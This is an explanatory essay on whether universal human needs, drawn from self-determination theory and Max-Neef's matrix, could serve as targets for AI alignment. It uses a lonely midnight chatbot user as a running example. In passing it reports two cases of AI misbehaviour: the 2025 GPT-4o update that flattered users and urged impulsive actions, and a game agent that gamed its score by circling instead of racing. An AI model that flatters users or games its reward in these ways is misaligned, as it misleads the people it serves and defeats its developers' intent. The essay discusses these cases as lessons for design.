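# Universal Human Needs as Goals for AI Systems

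## What it means to give an AI system human needs as its goal

A human need is something a person must have to avoid serious harm or to function well, whether or not they want it. Food and sleep clearly qualify, while company and some control over one's own life are more disputed. Several theories hold that all human beings share a small set of such needs, or of basic opportunities that play a similar role: self-determination theory in psychology, the needs theories of the economist Manfred Max-Neef and of Len Doyal and Ian Gough, and the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend or as they ought to, have begun to ask whether such a list could specify what an AI system should aim for. Developers today rely mostly on people's preferences, which a list of needs might replace or supplement.

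Suppose a user who lives alone writes to a chatbot at eleven at night and asks it to keep talking until morning. A system that served the instruction would do that, and might keep sending messages after the user had fallen asleep. One that served the user's immediate preference would make each reply as warm and absorbing as it could, because that is what the user likes in the moment. One that served the user's considered preferences, the ones they would have if informed and thinking clearly, might talk for an hour and then suggest stopping, if the user would say the next day that they wished they had slept. A system that served the user's needs would start from what the user lacks, which appears to be sleep and human company. It might still talk for a while, since an hour of conversation at a bad moment can do good, but it would also ask whether there is anyone the user could call. On many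 nights all four systems would give the same first reply and begin to behave differently only at around two in the morning.

Choosing between them is a problem of value specification, which means stating what an AI system should aim at or respect in a form that can guide its training, instructions or evaluation. The system's target is what it should promote or protect. Some developers write part of this specification in prose. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic uses the document in training them.

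Writing down a target still leaves problems to solve. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates a normative problem (deciding what the target should be), an epistemic one (finding out what people actually want and what an action will lead to) and a dynamic one (the target itself may change). The lonely user's case involves all three. Nobody has settled whether sleep should count for more than the request, the system can't observe whether the user has friends, and the user's wish for company at midnight may come partly from fifty earlier nights of talking to the system.

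The usual way around these problems is preference-based training, in which a model learns from people's choices between its outputs or their ratings of them. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will pick, and the developer adjusts the chatbot until the second model scores its answers highly. The score is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for the target, and the two can diverge when a system pursues the score hard. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, lists the assumptions behind this approach: that preferences adequately represent what people value, that rationality consists of maximising the satisfaction of preferences, and that fitting models to preference data is a sound way to make them safe. Anyone who proposes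 needs as a target rejects at least the first assumption. There are other reasons to doubt it too. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, points to the gap between what people say they prefer and what they do, and to a pair of experiments in which about half the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference do not allow.

### Six possible targets

The most useful overview of the options is *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), written at the AI company DeepMind. It describes six possible targets, mostly for the simple case of one person and one AI system, and identifies a difficulty with each.

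| Target | What the system does | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user tells it to do | Literalism: King Midas got the gold he asked for |
| Expressed intentions | What the user means it to do | People form misinformed or harmful intentions |
| Revealed preferences | What the user's behaviour suggests they prefer | People choose things that harm them |
| Informed preferences | What the user would want if rational and informed | A rational, informed person can still want to do harm |
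| Interest or well-being | What is objectively best for the user | One person's interests can clash with other people's claims |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, by an individual's or a society's lights | People disagree about the values and about who may choose them |

Needs belong in the fifth row. An AI system aligned with interests would pursue "the sorts of things that fulfil human needs", and Gabriel's examples include food, housing, good health, physical safety, schooling, ties with other people, self-respect and autonomy. This goal has an advantage over revealed preferences because some people hold adaptive preferences, shaped by the poor options they have had. Someone who has never had much may ask for little, and a system that learned only from their choices would go on giving them little. A system aimed at their interests would avoid this, and it would not help them harm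 themselves either.

Gabriel also thinks that disagreement about well-being is fairly narrow and that most people accept some core elements of it. He mostly asserts this without demonstrating it, and a good part of the case for making human needs an AI system's goal depends on it.

Even so, he does not think interests are enough. Stealing may be in a person's interest, but that does not give them a right to steal. An account based on interests also needs a rule for weighing one person's claims against another's and for deciding whether future people and animals count. It may also miss things that matter for their own sake, such as the natural environment. He proposes looking for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse. Interests keep a smaller role, alongside safety, as a "rough boundary condition" on acceptable AI, meaning that a system should not act to people's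 detriment, whatever else it does.

### Needs and wants

Needs theorists hold that needs depend on facts about human beings, so a person can be wrong about what they need. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, people want many things they do not need and fail to want some things they do need (the entry's example is how young children eat).

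The political theorist Brian Barry argued that every claim of need is short for "A needs X in order to Y", so its moral weight depends entirely on Y. An arsonist, for example, needs a match in order to start a fire. The philosopher David Wiggins answered that some needs are categorical, meaning that the word "need" already includes the purpose, which is to avoid harm to a human being. It would be bizarre, for instance, to ask what a baby needs a clean nappy for. Only this categorical sense could serve as a goal for an AI system, because without it any request that began with "I need" would qualify.

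McLeod (2011), in *Knowledge of Need*, argues that people learn what they need by inference or from being told, contrary to the common view that they simply feel their needs. McLeod compares a need to a medical condition, which has signs and symptoms. Trees have needs but no feelings. A person whose medicine causes thirst can feel thirsty without needing a drink, and someone with a stomach injury may need water but also need to avoid drinking it. On this view, a user's loneliness at midnight would be evidence about what they need, but fairly weak evidence about whether a chatbot can supply it.

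If people know their needs by inference, an AI system with a year of someone's conversations might infer them better than that person can, and a developer might take this as permission to overrule the person. The philosopher James Griffin has a good example against that step, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. A group of scholars must choose between a library extension and exercise equipment. They prefer the library, although it meets only an informed desire, while the equipment meets a need because it serves their health. It seems odd to insist on the equipment, and anyone who wants needs to override preferences has to explain why the scholars shouldn't get the library.

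Another worry is that needs may be wants that have become socially accepted. Refrigerators and internet access were once luxuries, and many people now call them needs. One reply is that a need is distinct from its satisfiers, the particular ways of meeting it, which may differ between people, places and times. *Needs and Artificial Intelligence* (Human and Watkins, 2022) gives the example of nutrition, a need that bread, rice or pizza can each satisfy. On this view, the internet is a new satisfier of an old need. But someone still has to say which need, and critics will suspect that a clever enough theorist can always find one.

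### Why the interest has grown

Preference-based training had a public failure in 2025. On 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the behaviour to too much attention to short-term feedback. The signals it uses to shape its models include users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

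In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google make this complaint more general. They argue that current training treats what people like in the moment as a reliable proxy for what will benefit them, and that the two diverge with repeated use. They review studies of thinking skills, relationships, emotional life and sense of self. In a year-long study of cancer specialists, early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise. The findings on companionship apply directly to the lonely user. AI companions can relieve loneliness in the short run, but over longer periods some people become dependent on them or less tolerant of the disagreement and delay that come with human friends. People who already have moderate social networks seem to do well, however, so the evidence doesn't support a blanket warning. Denton and colleagues also acknowledge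 that training is only one of several causes, and that long-run outcomes are hard to trace to any particular model behaviour.

Their remedy is to collect signals over whole conversations and over months or years, and to train for several objectives at once, balancing the present against the future, but they do not say what those objectives should be. They reject a single fixed conception of welfare, and ask developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by whose values. Measuring over a longer period does not settle those questions by itself. Developers of recommender systems, the software that picks posts and videos, switched from counting clicks to counting how long users stayed, which was still a proxy.

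*Constructive Alignment* (2026) offers a deeper reason to look beyond preferences, arguing that people partly form them while interacting with AI. A user may therefore be satisfied because the system respected them or because it trained them to be satisfied, and measuring satisfaction cannot distinguish the two. Much of the appeal of needs is that they might stay the same during the conversation, which could help distinguish these cases. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, use basic psychological needs in this way to frame dilemmas such as how to weigh AI companionship against human bonds. But needs may not stay the same either. Human and Watkins believe that people and technologies shape each other, and that AI can help create the needs it then serves.

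In 2022, Human and Watkins called for "needs-aware" AI. They imagine a continuum from needs-blind systems, which disregard needs in their design and use, to needs-based ones, which put needs at the centre. They think most commercial AI is needs-blind and meets needs only as a by-product, if at all. They leave out nearly everything a developer would have to know. They offer no list of needs and no way to measure them, and they do not think one universal definition is possible or even desirable, noting that health care alone has at least five interpretations of the word "need". They are open about these gaps, since they meant the article as a call to action. In a companion editorial, *Needs-aware Artificial Intelligence*, Watkins and Human (2022) warn that whoever defines needs, whether a company, a government or some future AI system, gains power over who gets what.

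*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose writers include people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, presents a broader form of the idea. It calls for AI systems that actively support human and ecological flourishing while remaining safe. It argues that safety work has built a "floor without ceiling", because a model can follow every rule and still leave its users worse off over the years. It proposes changes at every stage, from the choice of training data to long-term studies of users. Since such studies are slow, it suggests tracking immediate shifts in a user's sense of autonomy, competence and relatedness, the three needs of self-determination theory, as proxies for later well-being.

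Laukkonen and colleagues decline to choose between the main theories of well-being, and warn that a framework that treats the human good as universal or settled will soon become oppressive. Yet for measurement they use a short list of needs that its creators consider universal. They also leave open who has the standing to define flourishing and when a system may resist what a user asks for, which are the two questions that matter most in the case of the lonely user.

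### What job the list would do

Some of the disagreement about needs comes from people imagining different uses for the same list.

The most ambitious use of human needs is as a quantity to maximise. The developer would score how well a person's needs are met and train the system to raise that score. This is the most demanding use, because it requires a complete list of needs, good measurements and an aggregation rule, meaning a formula that combines scores on several needs, or for several people, into one ranking. An error in any of these can have serious consequences. Gabriel recalls an artificial agent that learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling for ever instead of finishing the race. He mentions satisficing, where the goal is only that people have enough of certain goods, as a partial remedy.

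If the list were used as a floor, it would set a minimum level of each need to which a person is entitled, and the system would follow the user's wishes as long as nobody fell below it. This is close to Gabriel's boundary condition. It does not require anyone to say what the best life is. The lonely user could have the conversation on most nights, and the system would object only once the lost sleep became dangerous. But somebody has to set the minimum levels, and Gabriel notes that trained systems tend to respect constraints only approximately. A floor can also be made of things other than needs. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a "non-negotiable floor" of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with room for different values above it. Those constraints would not stop a chatbot from talking to the user all night.

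The modest way to use human needs is as a checklist for evaluation. Developers would train the system however they liked, then test whether people who used it for some months slept less, saw fewer friends or felt less able to run their own lives. Rough measures might be enough, because a bad result only has to prompt a closer look. This use stops being modest once a laboratory rewards a model for passing, because the test scores then become a proxy like any other.

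Whether a list of needs could do any of this depends on five questions. Do people everywhere share these needs, or mainly the people who wrote the list? Does the list cover what people value, or does it leave out things that some people would gladly give up sleep and company for? Can anyone measure needs well enough to train or test a system? When needs conflict, within one person or between people, which should take priority? And could a system learn to make someone who is still alone feel that their need for company is met?

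## The case for three psychological needs: self-determination theory

Self-determination theory is a theory of motivation and well-being that the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed with many colleagues. One part of it, basic psychological need theory, holds that everyone has three psychological needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest tracking these needs as early signs of how an AI system will affect its users' well-being.

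*Basic psychological need theory* (Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens, 2020) defines a psychological need as a nutrient essential for a person's adjustment, integrity and growth. This resembles the philosophers' idea that people need whatever keeps them from harm, but psychologists have turned it into a testable claim. For example, if people who lack autonomy fare just as well as everyone else, autonomy is not a need.

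### Autonomy, competence and relatedness

Competence is the experience of being effective and mastering things. People satisfy this need by using and extending their skills, and when it is frustrated they feel failure or helplessness. Relatedness is the experience of warmth, closeness and mattering to others. When it is frustrated, people feel excluded or lonely. Autonomy is the experience of acting willingly and endorsing what one does as one's own. When it is frustrated, people feel pressured by others or by their own guilt.

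Of the three needs, readers most often misunderstand autonomy, because in everyday English the word suggests independence. Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2015), in *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures*, distinguish the two. A woman who asks her mother which job to take, and gladly follows the advice, is acting autonomously. A young man whose parents have pushed him into living alone is independent but not autonomous. Chen and colleagues cite studies of adolescents in Belgium, China and Greece that measured the two separately, by asking who made a decision and how willingly the adolescent accepted it. Willingness is more closely linked to well-being than who makes the decision.

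Someone who happily hands their tax return to an AI system every year has lost no autonomy in the theory's sense. They may have lost some competence, if they once knew how to do it and cared about being able to. Dependence on AI frustrates autonomy when the person feels unable to stop or goes along with suggestions they don't really accept.

Acting willingly doesn't require enjoyment either. Few people enjoy changing nappies, but most parents endorse doing it. The theory distinguishes several kinds of motivation, ranging from outside pressure (a reward or a punishment) to guilt, then seeing the value of an activity, then interest in the activity itself. Deci, Ryan and their colleagues use the term "internalisation" for the process by which people make an outside demand their own.

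Researchers identified the three needs by studying these kinds of motivation. They found that positive feedback made people more interested in an activity, while paying them for an activity they already liked could make them less interested, presumably because the reward began to feel like control. From these results they inferred needs for competence and autonomy. They added relatedness after studies of internalisation showed that people take on a value more fully when they feel connected to whoever is encouraging it.

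### Nine criteria for a basic need

Many other needs could be proposed for the list, and Vansteenkiste and colleagues set out nine criteria for deciding which belong on it. The first five in the table below are the basic ones, and the other four follow from them. The right-hand column applies each criterion to competence, with evidence from their review and from Chen and colleagues' samples of students.

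| Criterion | What it requires | How competence fares |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | The need concerns the mind, not the body | Feeling effective is an experience, unlike a lack of food |
| Essential | Satisfaction goes with well-being, and frustration with ill-being | Students who felt competent had more vitality, and those who felt like failures had more depressive symptoms |
| Inherent | The need evolved as part of human nature | Mastering one's surroundings plausibly helped people survive, but the evidence is indirect |
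| Distinct | It has its own experiences, and does not arise only when another need goes unmet | Questionnaire answers about competence cluster apart from those about autonomy and relatedness |
| Universal | It matters to everyone, whatever their culture, personality or wishes | The link with well-being was no weaker among students with little desire for more competence |
| Pervasive | Its effects appear in thought, feeling, behaviour and biology | Its links range from interest in a task to depressive symptoms |
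| Content-specific | Particular experiences and behaviours go with it, and people can describe them | Extending a skill satisfies it, and failing at a task frustrates it |
| Directional | It leads people to seek satisfying situations and to respond when something thwarts it | After negative feedback in an experiment, resilient people paid more attention to cues about competence |
| Explanatory | It accounts for some of the effect that social surroundings have on people | Positive feedback makes an activity more enjoyable, and felt competence explains why |

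Competence does well, though not equally well everywhere. The "inherent" criterion is the hardest to test. Vansteenkiste and colleagues rely mainly on theory here, and on the idea that nobody could function fully if the three needs meant nothing to them. They also cite a study in which people who reported more need satisfaction had more grey matter in the ventral striatum, a brain region involved in reward, but a correlation in adult brains can't show that a need evolved.

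Vansteenkiste and colleagues reject self-esteem as a basic need because it is not distinct enough from the other three. People mostly worry about their worth when one of those needs is frustrated, and they feel better about themselves when the needs are satisfied. Self-esteem is therefore more like a result of having one's needs met, even though it is psychological, people often mention it when they describe their most satisfying experiences, and other theories treat it as fundamental. The desires for security and for power fail to qualify for a similar reason, since they tend to grow when people feel uncared for or trapped.

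The example of self-esteem shows how the criteria could help an AI developer. A chatbot that aimed to raise users' self-esteem would have a strong reason to flatter them, the way GPT-4o did in April 2025. One that aimed to build their competence would have a reason to help them get better at something, which would sometimes mean telling them their work was poor.

One reason to be careful with this test is that it favours the needs already on the list. A proposed need has to predict well-being over and above autonomy, competence and relatedness, and proposals such as novelty, morality and beneficence have not yet been added. Competence itself might have had trouble passing in one of Chen and colleagues' analyses, where it added nothing to the prediction of life satisfaction once autonomy and relatedness were in the model, although it did predict vitality more strongly than they did.

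The "psychological" criterion also rules out food, sleep and physical safety by definition, so the three needs can only be the psychological part of a longer list. Vansteenkiste and colleagues do not think physical needs are unimportant, and they review studies in which people with frustrated psychological needs sleep worse. But a developer who took the three needs as a complete target would leave out sleep, which the lonely user at midnight needs at least as much as company.

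### Satisfaction and frustration

Researchers once treated need satisfaction as something people have more or less of. They now measure satisfaction and frustration separately, because a need can go unsatisfied without being frustrated. The Center for Self-Determination Theory's *Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale (BPNSFS)* page gives examples. An employee may feel no strong bond with colleagues on a given day without feeling shut out by them, and a child may find a lesson dull without feeling forced to do it. Frustration does imply low satisfaction, however, since someone who feels shut out has little of their need for relatedness met.

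The BPNSFS is the most widely used questionnaire for the three needs. It has 24 statements, four for the satisfaction and four for the frustration of each need, and people rate each statement from 1 ("completely untrue") to 5 ("completely true"). These are typical:

| Need | Satisfaction | Frustration |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | "I feel that my decisions reflect what I really want" | "My daily activities feel like a chain of obligations" |
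| Competence | "I feel capable at what I do" | "I feel insecure about my abilities" |
| Relatedness | "I feel that the people I care about also care about me" | "I feel the relationships I have are just superficial" |

Chen and colleagues built the scale with 1,051 university students in the United States, China, Belgium and Peru. They began with 42 statements. A six-factor statistical model, which separated satisfaction from frustration for each need, fitted the answers clearly better than a three-factor model with one factor per need. They then dropped statements that worked badly, including some that seemed to mean different things in different countries. Two of these were about having "a real say" and doing things "my own way", which Chinese students may have read as statements about independence.

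Measuring satisfaction and frustration separately was useful for prediction. Satisfaction was linked to life satisfaction and vitality but had no separate link to depressive symptoms. Frustration was strongly linked to depressive symptoms (a coefficient of 0.60, where 1 would be roughly a perfect match) and only weakly to lower life satisfaction (−0.19). Overall satisfaction and overall frustration were still strongly correlated in this sample (−0.84), so most students who were high on one were low on the other.

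The distinction between need frustration and need satisfaction fits two possible uses of a list of needs for an AI system. As a minimum standard, whatever else the system does, it should not leave users feeling pressured, incapable or rejected. Satisfaction is more like a goal the system might promote, though a chatbot that helps a user reset a password doesn't need to do much for their relatedness.

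Chen and colleagues also tested whether satisfying these needs benefits people regardless of how much they value or want them, which is what separates needs from wants. If autonomy is good only for people who care about it, it is a preference, and an AI system could simply ask people whether they want it. The researchers asked 685 adolescents in Belgium and China how much they valued each need, and asked participants in the four-country study how much they wanted more of it. Neither valuing a need nor wanting more of it significantly changed the link between satisfaction and well-being. In the four-country study, people whose needs were frustrated tended to want more satisfaction, so a strong desire may partly be a sign of an unmet need.

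This is some of the best evidence that people can benefit from something they do not ask for, and a needs-based target depends on this being true. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the students reported everything about themselves at one time, and the main tests in the four-country study used half the sample, about 526 people, which is few for detecting a small difference between those who want a thing and those who don't.

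### The evidence on supporting people's needs

An AI system can't give anyone autonomy or competence directly, but it can behave in ways that make them more or less likely, as teachers, parents and managers do. Much of the research on the theory concerns that kind of behaviour. The largest summary of this research, *Interpersonal Supports for Basic Psychological Needs and Their Relations With Motivation, Well-Being* (Slemp, Field and colleagues, 2024), is a meta-analysis that pools the results of earlier studies, covering 881 independent samples and 443,556 people from classrooms, workplaces, sports teams, families and clinics.

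Slemp and colleagues looked at three kinds of support. Autonomy support includes offering choices, giving reasons for a request and accepting how the other person feels about it. Competence support includes clear expectations, useful feedback and tasks that match a person's ability. Relatedness support includes showing interest and care. The table gives the average correlations, corrected for measurement error. Slemp and colleagues treat 0.15 as weak, 0.25 as moderate and 0.35 as strong.

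| Outcome | Autonomy support | Competence support | Relatedness support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy satisfaction | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Competence satisfaction | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Relatedness satisfaction | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Satisfaction with life | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Performance, all kinds | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

People who get this kind of support report that their needs are better satisfied and that they are happier with their lives. The links with performance are much weaker, and competence support had almost no link with academic performance (0.03). Developers therefore can't count on need support to raise test scores as well.

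The three kinds of support correlate with one another at about 0.7, so a teacher who offers choices usually also gives good feedback and is kind. Each kind still explains some need satisfaction that the others don't. Autonomy support alone accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in relatedness satisfaction, and all three together accounted for 39 per cent. The gain was smaller for autonomy and competence satisfaction.

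This meta-analysis is less decisive than its large number of participants may suggest. More than 70 per cent of the studies measured everything at a single time, so they can't show which way the influence runs. For example, a teacher may be warmer towards pupils who are already cheerful and doing well. In many studies the same person rated both the support and their own satisfaction, and a good mood could raise both ratings. Some of the correlations were smaller when the two measurements were further apart in time, as one would expect if passing moods explained part of the link. The results also varied a great deal between studies, partly because researchers used as many as 60 different measures of autonomy support, and Slemp and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance. They do cite experiments in which more supportive behaviour improved other people's motivation and well-being,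 and those are better evidence of cause.

The findings may also not apply to support from AI, because the support in these studies came from people. A reason or a choice is probably still useful when software provides it. But care may be satisfying partly because people believe that somebody actually cares, and whether a system could fake this is a question for later.

### What a developer would get from the theory

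The three needs are attractive as a target partly for practical reasons. Self-determination theory supplies the list and the measures that were missing from Human and Watkins's call for needs-aware AI. A developer can easily keep three needs in mind when writing instructions for a model or grading its conversations. The criteria give critics a definite way to argue for adding or removing a need, so the list doesn't depend on one philosopher's intuitions. Vansteenkiste and colleagues already use the needs to judge schools, workplaces and whole societies by how far they support the people in them, and judging a chatbot the same way would be a fairly small step.

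The theory's more important attraction is that it counts autonomy as a need. A system that aimed to support autonomy as well as health would have a reason to let Griffin's scholars have their library, because forcing exercise equipment on them would do some harm by the system's own standard. This partly addresses the usual fear that an AI system given a theory of what is good for people will start to overrule them. People's wishes would count for something even where they conflicted with their other needs. The theory does not specify how much they should count, so it does not fully answer Griffin.

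For example, suppose a sixteen-year-old asks an AI tutor for the answers to ten quadratic equations due the next morning. If the developer had trained the tutor on students' ratings at the end of each session, it would probably have learned to give ten complete, neatly set out solutions and some praise. The student would go to bed early and give the session a good rating.

A tutor guided by the three needs would use some of the supportive behaviour Slemp and colleagues describe. It might start by agreeing that ten equations are a lot for one evening, then offer a choice between solving the first one together and studying a finished example before trying the next alone. It would explain why the method is worth learning, point to the exact step where the student made a mistake, and give fewer hints as they improved. It might also suggest comparing answers with a classmate. Slemp and colleagues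 found that, after accounting for peer support, support from teachers, parents and other authority figures explained less than an additional 1 per cent of the variation in relatedness satisfaction. This gives some reason to think that a tutor should not try to be the student's friend, though only a handful of samples measured peers' support for relatedness.

If the student still wanted the answers, a flat refusal with a lecture about effort would be the sort of pressure that frustrates autonomy. The tutor would do better to tell the student plainly what they would miss and then let them decide, at least when the homework is only practice. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026) proposes a set of AI roles along these lines for virtual and augmented reality, including a tutor, a coach and an adviser. The support fades as the user's skill grows, and the user can always endorse, contest or override what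 the system does. This is a design proposal without test results.

A developer could build a similar tutor from ratings collected after the exam, but the theory predicts in advance what end-of-session ratings will miss.

### An experiment on goals written by AI

*Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing that kind of prediction. Its 470 participants were American adults who had not yet made any New Year's resolutions. All of them wrote at least 100 words reflecting on the past year. Half, chosen at random, then wrote three personal goals. For the other half, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote three goals based on the reflection, and the participants retyped them word for word so that both groups did some typing. Both groups' goals were supposed to be "SMART" (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound).

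The AI's goals were far better by that formula. A second AI model gave them an average score of 4.69 out of 5, against 3.70 for the goals that people had written themselves, and human raters who scored a sample of 90 goals agreed. The difference was 2.26 standard deviations, and psychologists consider 0.8 large.

The participants' own answers went the other way. On scales from 1 to 7:

| Measure | Wrote their own goals | AI wrote the goals |
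|---|---|---|
| Ownership (feeling that the goals are "mine") | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Importance | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Confidence in achieving the goals | 5.70 | 4.98 |

Two weeks later, 332 of the participants answered a follow-up survey. Of those who had written their own goals, 72.8 per cent had taken some action on at least two of them, compared with 46.6 per cent of those given goals by the AI. The participants who had written their own goals also remembered them better, even though the AI's goals were full of numbers and deadlines, which should make a goal easy to remember.

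Self-determination theory predicts most of this. A goal motivates people when they endorse it, and even an excellent goal from outside still has to become their own, which mostly did not happen within two weeks. Chi and colleagues found that the loss of ownership statistically accounted for most or all of the drop in commitment, importance and confidence, and for about a third of the difference in action. The quality of the goals accounted for none of the drop in those three ratings. The drop in confidence is especially informative because Chi and colleagues had used goal-setting theory to predict that the AI's clearer goals would leave people at least as confident. That rival theory says well-formed goals make success seem more attainable.

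The loss of ownership was about 55 per cent larger among people with little general confidence in their abilities than among people with a lot of it. The less confident people are plausibly the most likely to ask an AI for help with their goals, and the ones a helpful designer would be most tempted to let the AI do all the work for.

However, the experiment supports the theory only indirectly. Chi and colleagues measured psychological ownership, which they distinguish from autonomous motivation, and did not use the BPNSFS or any other measure of need satisfaction. Theories of ownership make the same prediction without reference to needs. The "importance" item, which asked whether a goal "reflects what I truly want", is very close to one of the autonomy statements in the BPNSFS, but this similarity is no substitute for measuring the need. The participants also reported their own actions, and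 they could not edit what the AI gave them, whereas most people could in real life.

The result counts against ratings of the output itself, but not against every use of people's ratings. A rater who picks the better of two AI-written goals never sees the alternative in which the AI asks a few questions and lets the person write. The participants, however, noticed the problem at once, and a developer who had asked them "does this feel like your goal?" would have learned about it in the first session.

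Chi and colleagues recommend something like that alternative, in which the user writes a first draft and the AI suggests improvements, but they have not tested it. In an earlier study that they discuss, Schimpf and colleagues built chatbots that guided people through writing their own goals. The goals got better, but people were no more committed to them.

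## The case for separating needs from ways of meeting them: Max-Neef, Doyal and Gough

A developer building an AI system to look after people's sleep, housing or safety would want a longer list of needs than the three in self-determination theory. Longer lists tend to include local customs. Everyone needs a home, for example, but a rule about whether three generations should share one would be wrong in many of the places where people use the system. Two theories from the late twentieth century try to avoid this problem by fixing the list of needs and leaving open how people meet them.

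The older theory came out of a project on Latin American development that the Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef directed in 1985 and 1986. In *Human Scale Development*, Max-Neef, Elizalde and Hopenhayn (1991) criticize governments for measuring development by the growth of objects, using figures like gross national product, instead of by the quality of people's lives. That quality depends on how well people can satisfy their fundamental needs, so they had to identify those needs.

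Max-Neef and colleagues argue that human needs are few, and the same in every culture and period of history. They blame the common assumption that needs are endless, keep changing and differ from culture to culture on a confusion between needs and satisfiers, the ways of meeting them. In their scheme, food and shelter are satisfiers of the need for subsistence, and schooling, study and meditation of the need for understanding.

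### Nine needs in thirty-six boxes

Their nine needs are subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness, creation, identity and freedom. By idleness they mean free time and a mind at rest. They insist that this isn't laziness, and they think creative work depends on it.

They cross the nine needs with four columns to make a matrix of 36 boxes. "Being" holds personal or collective attributes, "having" holds institutions, norms and other non-material tools, and "doing" holds actions. "Interacting" holds places and settings, and is a makeshift translation of the Spanish *estar*, to be somewhere. These three rows, which are shortened, bear on the lonely user at midnight:

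| Need | Being | Having | Doing | Interacting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsistence | Physical and mental health | Food, shelter, work | Feed, rest, work | Living environment |
| Affection | Self-esteem, respect, generosity | Friendships, family, relationships with nature | Caress, share, express emotions, take care of | Privacy, home, spaces of togetherness |
| Participation | Receptiveness, dedication | Rights, responsibilities, work | Cooperate, dissent, express opinions | Associations, churches, neighbourhoods |

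The entries are only examples of satisfiers, since other groups would fill in the boxes differently. Designers of companion chatbots could still learn from the affection row. Conversation is a small part of that row, which also includes taking care of someone. A companion that never needs anything gives its user little chance to do that.

Max-Neef and colleagues also distinguish satisfiers from economic goods, the objects that make a satisfier work better or worse. Studying is a satisfier of the need for understanding, and a book or a computer is a good that helps with it. On this scheme a chatbot is an economic good, and the satisfier is what the person does with it and the arrangements around it, such as who pays and who can read the conversations.

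Max-Neef and colleagues admit they have little evidence that the nine needs are constant. They appeal to common sense, guess that identity and freedom emerged later in human evolution than the other seven, and leave out transcendence because they don't yet consider it universal. They describe the nine as a proposal that still has to be tested against cross-cultural evidence, and a developer should treat them the same way.

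### Five kinds of satisfier

The list is probably not the most valuable part of the theory. Gasper (2023), in *Understanding Max-Neef's model of human needs as a practical toolkit*, thinks Max-Neef's distinctive contribution was to enrich thinking about satisfiers, and finds people still using the model 35 years later. Max-Neef and colleagues sort satisfiers into five kinds:

| Kind | Effect | Example |
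|---|---|---|
| Violator | Destroys the chance of satisfying the need it is supposed to serve, and harms others | An arms race, for protection |
| Pseudo-satisfier | Gives a false sense of satisfying a need | Status symbols, for identity |
| Inhibiting satisfier | Satisfies one need, usually to excess, and so gets in the way of others | An overprotective family, which provides protection at the cost of freedom and identity |
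| Singular satisfier | Satisfies one need and leaves the rest alone | Insurance, for protection |
| Synergic satisfier | Satisfies one need and helps with others | Educational games, for idleness, which also help with understanding and creation |

The kinds of satisfier also tend to differ in origin. Violators are imposed by someone in authority, while pseudo-satisfiers spread through advertising and other persuasion. Inhibiting satisfiers mostly come from custom, and singular satisfiers come from institutions. Synergic satisfiers come from communities acting for themselves, though a government may encourage them.

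The same type of good can belong to more than one class of satisfier. Max-Neef and colleagues count commercial television as an inhibiting satisfier and cultural television as a synergic one. They class curative medicine as a singular satisfier, preventive medicine as a synergic one, and medicine based on the principle of "a pill for every ill" as a pseudo-satisfier.

### One chatbot, five designs

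The same goes for companion chatbots, which did not exist when Max-Neef and colleagues were writing. Suppose that five companies build companions on the same underlying model. Their designs could fall into all five classes:

| Design | Kind of satisfier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A landlord makes elderly tenants talk to it every day for their safety, and reads the transcripts | Violator (protection) | Tenants stop mentioning falls and low moods, so they are less safe, and they have lost some freedom as well |
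| It tells users that it loves them and has missed them, and charges for warmer replies | Pseudo-satisfier (affection) | Users feel loved without having gained anyone who cares about them |
| It listens well, at any hour, for as long as the user likes | Inhibiting satisfier (affection) | The comfort is real, but the user sleeps less and stops ringing friends |
| It offers half an hour of conversation in the evening and then stops | Singular satisfier (affection) | The user feels somewhat better and the rest of their life stays as it was |
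| It talks for a while, then helps the user answer an old friend's message or find a choir, and a local group can change how it does this | Synergic satisfier (affection) | The user gets some comfort now, and more chances of participation and identity later |

Even a complete description of the design would not always be enough to classify the product. A nurse on night shifts, with plenty of friends who are asleep when she gets home, might use the all-hours listener for a year without losing anything, which would make it a singular satisfier for her. A man whose wife has just died might start using it and stop seeing his neighbours within a month. Human and Watkins describe the general problem that one satisfier can serve several needs, one need can call for several satisfiers, and these connections change with the time and place. A developer therefore can't rely on a single classification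 made before release.

Max-Neef and colleagues also expect synergic satisfiers to come from the people who use them, so a company that designed the ideal companion at its headquarters and shipped it to everyone would only partly follow their approach. On their view, the company should try to do little more than supply a tool that a tenants' association or a bereavement group can adapt.

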